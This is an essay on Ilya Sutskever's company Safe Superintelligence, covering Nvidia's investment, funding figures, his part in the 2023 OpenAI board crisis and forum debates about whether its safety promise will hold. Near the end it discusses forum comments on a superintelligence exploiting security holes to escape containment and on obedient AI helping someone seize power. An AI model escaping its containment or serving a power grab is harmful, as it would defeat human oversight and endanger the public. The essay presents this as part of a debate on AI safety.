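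The well-known $5 billion figure comes from *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* (Seetharaman, 2026), which attributed it to a single unnamed source. The article described the money as an equity investment, meaning Nvidia would receive shares. Bloomberg reported only that the deal was worth multiple billions.

Globes thought SSI would probably repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors. That would make the deal much cheaper for Nvidia than it looks, because Nvidia has recently kept roughly 70 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of making its products. If SSI spent the whole $5 billion on Nvidia's hardware, Nvidia would get a $5 billion stake for about $1.5 billion in manufacturing costs. But Nvidia saves nothing if other customers would have bought the same chips, which is quite likely when chips are scarce.

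Nvidia said it invested after "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research. Its investment should be some evidence that the research is promising, because Nvidia's engineers can judge such work better than most pension funds can. But Nvidia sells chips and can profit from SSI even if the research fails, so its investment is weaker evidence than the same sum from an investor who doesn't sell them. In the funding thread, gizajob answered "Nvidia" when openrisk wondered who the financial winners of the AI boom would be.

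Reports differ slightly on how much SSI has raised. The 2024 and 2025 rounds add up to $3 billion, the figure Sutskever gave in November 2025, and Nvidia's $5 billion would bring the total to $8 billion. SiliconANGLE, using data from the research firm PitchBook, reported "more than $7 billion" on the day of the Nvidia deal, and Globes wrote $7 billion a month later. The simplest explanation is that these totals include Nvidia's money and are rounded or estimated. If they don't include it, SSI must have raised about $4 billion more between November 2025 and July 2026 without attracting much attention, for a total of around $12 billion.

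PitchBook and Dina both still listed SSI's valuation as $32 billion in July 2026. That is probably the 2025 price carried forward, since SSI and Nvidia didn't disclose what Nvidia paid per share. If Nvidia paid the old price, SSI's earlier investors had made no further paper gains for over a year. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in the spring of 2025 to a reported $1.25 trillion in November 2026. An investor who bought into SSI in April 2025 would have done much better with OpenAI, which already had products to sell.

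## Whether "safe" would go the way of "open" at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a charity that promised to share its research. By 2024 it was selling subscriptions and telling outsiders little about how its models worked. In the Hacker News thread about SSI's funding, twobitshifter predicted that SSI's superintelligence would be about as safe as OpenAI is open. Sutskever co-founded both companies.

### The board crisis

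In November 2023 Sutskever sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. He and three other directors voted to dismiss Altman, who they said had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter demanding Altman's return and the board's resignation. Sutskever said he regretted his part and signed the letter too. Altman was back after five days, while Sutskever lost his board seat and left the company in May 2024. OpenAI then broke up his "Superalignment" team, which had worked on keeping AI in line with human values once it became smarter than people.

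The funding thread was about a Reuters story, printed in Business Day (2024), that covered most of these events. Commenters could therefore know that Sutskever had turned on Altman and then changed his mind, but they had little information about why.

Sutskever explained himself under oath on 1 October 2025, in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, had brought against OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit origins. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he describes a 52-page memo that the three independent directors had asked him to write for them. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever thought the directors should dismiss Altman, and he kept the memo from Altman for fear that Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

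Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) covers his testimony at the trial the following May. The deposition differs slightly from that headline. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but he was waiting until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman, and he collected the screenshots when directors asked for them.

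Most or all of those screenshots came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever repeated her accounts of what other executives had said and done because it "didn't occur" to him to ask them. He also thought the board had rushed, and he hadn't expected the employees to feel strongly either way. This record isn't encouraging for someone who plans to judge whether a superintelligence is safe, though he said he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

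One of the memo's claims now has more support. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. The memo has a section on what looks like the same incident.

At the trial, Sutskever said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. That is the clearest link he drew between the dismissal and safety, as most of his complaints were about honesty and management. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever changed sides to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. The Observer takes his phrase "Hail Mary" to mean this reversal, while ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* takes it to mean the dismissal. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury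 rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

Nobody on Hacker News could have read this testimony in 2024, but commenters hardly needed it for the arguments they made. Nobody in the mirror of the funding thread mentions Altman, though the launch thread, which is unreadable, may have been different. The commenters who brought up OpenAI's past were thinking about its money and its broken promises.

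### Why Sutskever started again

Journalists were more interested in the feud. The technology writer M.G. Siegler took the new company's name as a rebuke, and suggested that to its founders, OpenAI should perhaps be called "Unsafe Superintelligence". On this reading, Sutskever was trying again where the board had failed. Hetzner, who described the board crisis as a mutiny, presented SSI more as the next move of the man who had lost. Both could be right, since people who lose a power struggle often sincerely believe the winner is dangerous.

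Sutskever's account fits neither very well. He told a lawyer that he left OpenAI because he had "a big new vision" that felt more suitable for a new company, and he described SSI's purpose as "a new and different kind of research". Torginus's charitable guess in the funding thread was close to this. But Sutskever had good reasons not to describe SSI as a judgment on OpenAI, because he still owned OpenAI shares, worth about $7 billion by May 2026, and thought that the company was probably paying his lawyers.

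### Whether investment corrupts a mission

Koolala asked whether $1 billion from investors would corrupt SSI's "safe vision" just as $1 billion had corrupted OpenAI's promise of openness. Null0pointer agreed that investment inevitably corrupts a company's mission, but saw no way to avoid this because AI research is so expensive.

In 2015 OpenAI's founders promised to encourage researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world. But early in 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He took "open" to mean that everyone should benefit from AI, and thought OpenAI didn't have to share the science. OpenAI published this email in March 2024, six months before the funding thread. So the public promise was stronger than at least one founder intended, which should worry readers of SSI's founding statement more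 than the investment does.

The part about money is also less simple than koolala suggested. OpenAI's first backers pledged $1 billion in 2015, but as jchonphoenix pointed out, that was a donation, and nobody expected a return. Koolala presumably meant the $1 billion that Microsoft invested in July 2019. Five months before that deal, OpenAI declined to release the full version of its text generator GPT-2 because people might misuse it. When it kept the design of GPT-4 secret in 2023, it cited both competition and safety, and Sutskever publicly defended the secrecy. A company with investors and competitors does have more to lose by publishing. But OpenAI gave up some of its openness citing safety, so its history is an odd basis for predicting that SSI will give up safety.

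Commenters could instead have cited what happened to OpenAI's safety promises, which is much closer to what koolala feared for SSI. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ten months later OpenAI had disbanded the team, and Jan Leike, who had led it with Sutskever, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

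SSI took outside money within months of its founding, whereas OpenAI lived on donations for over three years. Gross told Reuters that SSI wanted investors who supported its mission, including its plan to spend "a couple of years" on research and development before bringing its product to market. Those two years ran out around September 2026. SSI also promised only that its business model would protect it from "short-term" commercial pressures. On a forum for effective altruists, whose movement takes AI risk seriously, one person asked whether the founders still meant to profit immensely from AGI in the long run. If they do, the commercial pressure will be greatest when the company has something powerful to sell.

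When one commenter took Sutskever at his word that SSI would sell nothing before superintelligence, lupire replied, "Money changes people." Sutskever has since become less firm about that plan. But he is a poor example of someone led by money. He testified, according to ABC7 News, that he turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, and he later refused Meta's offer for SSI. His $7 billion in OpenAI shares also makes it easier for him than for SSI's investors to put principle ahead of profit.

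Fnordpiglet thought it strange to assume that profit makes companies unsafe, since many make money because their products are safer than their competitors'. Riku_iki expected banks and governments to pay for AI that someone else had declared safe, so that they could blame the seller for mistakes. These are good objections to the analogy with "open", because a safer product may win a laboratory customers, whereas publishing its methods gives them to its rivals.

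But customers reward only the kinds of safety they can check. A bank can find out whether a model leaks account numbers, but not easily whether it would help to seize a power grid in three years' time, and most of the harm from that would fall on others. Avocardio thought unsafe AI looked much more profitable, because a careful company would have to spend twice as long on red-teaming (attacking its own system to find faults) before it could sell anything. Outsiders could also tell that OpenAI had become less open, because it published less, but they probably wouldn't notice if SSI cut corners on safety.

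### Who could overrule Sutskever

When koolala asked about paying back billions, astrange replied "you just don't pay it back" and suggested that SSI could treat its investors as customers who were paying to feel cool. Astrange added that SSI should probably be a public benefit company "if they're going to talk like that".

In Delaware, where many start-ups incorporate, the directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance a stated public purpose against the shareholders' financial interests. This duty is fairly weak protection, because only shareholders can sue to enforce it. It would mainly help directors who already wanted to turn down a lucrative but dangerous deal.

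SSI has a "regular for-profit structure", according to Business Day. OpenAI's structure in 2023 was much stranger, with a nonprofit board in charge of a company that had investors. OpenAI chose this structure for safety's sake, and it allowed Sutskever and the other directors to dismiss Altman. OpenAI finished its for-profit conversion in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Its business is now a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit can still appoint and remove the directors, and a safety committee can halt the release of a model. On paper, OpenAI has more checks than SSI is known to have. How SSI divides votes between Sutskever and its investors doesn't seem to be public.

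Sutskever may have concluded that such checks don't work, since OpenAI's employees overturned the board's decision within a week. A founder who controls an ordinary company is harder to push out, but a great deal then depends on Sutskever. He testified that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at wielding power, and that a saint would find it very hard to get there. Someone who believes that ought to want a way to remove the person in charge.

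Another commenter on the effective altruists' forum saw no reason to trust Sutskever, arguing that the board would have held out better if he hadn't backed Altman's return. The deposition strengthens this criticism. During the crisis, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman. Helen Toner, one of the directors, replied that allowing its destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but at the time his answer was "definitely" no. His position was defensible, because nobody had shown that OpenAI was about to cause a disaster. Still, SSI's promise to keep safety ahead of capabilities may one day require him to stop his own company, and he chose to save OpenAI the only time he faced a similar choice.

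### One more competitor

Another commenter on that forum described a pattern: a disgruntled engineer leaves an AI company to found a safer one, the market takes over, and the result is another competitor. Zvi Mowshowitz objected to SSI on similar grounds in *AI #69*. Koolala and twobitshifter expected SSI to break its promise. The objection about competition applies even if the founders are sincere, because their company can still make other laboratories hurry.

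Anthropic is the obvious precedent. Seven former OpenAI leaders formed it, and Ortutay and O'Brien now count it among OpenAI's main competitors, with both companies preparing to go public. Siegler supposed it was good news that all these start-ups would push one another, then asked "towards what, exactly?" But Anthropic has also published a lot of safety research, and the race was already fast when SSI joined it with ten employees. People who object to every breakaway should say what an unhappy researcher ought to do instead. Sutskever wouldn't have achieved much by staying at OpenAI once he had lost his influence there.

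Sutskever once had a chance to reduce the number of competitors. The weekend after Altman's dismissal, OpenAI's remaining directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever testified that the others were "a lot more supportive" than he was, and that the talks soon ended over practical obstacles. When a lawyer asked why he opposed the merger, he said, "I just didn't want to." In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had at least promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead, but SSI made no such promise in its founding statement.

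### What "safe" means

Sutskever's comparison with nuclear safety suggests he wants to prevent catastrophes. Whiplash451 suggested a milder aim, comparing SSI to Tandem Computers, which sold machines that kept running when a part failed. On this view, Sutskever wanted language models that no longer make things up.

Logicchains thought "safe" meant "aligned with the people controlling it" and argued that a superhuman AI that blindly obeyed would be incredibly valuable to any would-be despot. Elsewhere in the thread, trashtester suggested that an owner with 50 million robots that could do anything from carpentry to riot policing might be able to take over a country by force. Digging replied to logicchains that safety doesn't mean obedience, and that we might get obedience anyway, but only because safety is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

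Digging is right about how Sutskever uses the word "safe". On launch day he told Bloomberg that a safe superintelligence should at the very least not harm humanity on a large scale, and that he wanted it to act on values such as liberty and democracy. In his 2025 interview with Patel he favoured an AI that cares about all sentient life, including other AIs. Patel objected that AIs might come to vastly outnumber people, and Sutskever conceded that his criterion might not be the best one. Such an AI probably wouldn't serve a despot, but it might also not take orders from SSI.

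Logicchains makes a better point, that companies and governments will pay for AI that is reliable and does what they tell it. So fnordpiglet's profitable safety is mostly the kind that whiplash451 described. SSI could earn a fortune from a dependable, obedient system that fell well short of what Sutskever told Bloomberg he wanted.

Twobitshifter doubted that anyone could contain a superintelligence, arguing that people can't write critical software without huge security holes and that something smarter than us would need only one. The commenter's example was CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. Stuckkeys replied that CrowdStrike should never have had such deep access to Windows, and that a superintelligence could patch any flaw instantly. But it would patch the flaws in its own containment only if it wanted to stay contained,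 and we don't know that it would.

A more promising answer is to build an AI that doesn't want to escape. Kvee linked to an essay arguing that good values may carry over to new situations better than abilities do. If so, containment would matter less, though a sensible company would still want it in case the values turned out wrong.

Outsiders can't tell which of these problems SSI is working on. It lacks published research, and 机器之心 noted in late August 2026 that its website had long offered little except the mission statement and a way to apply for jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic publish policies on which risks should hold back a model, so critics can at least catch them breaking their own rules.
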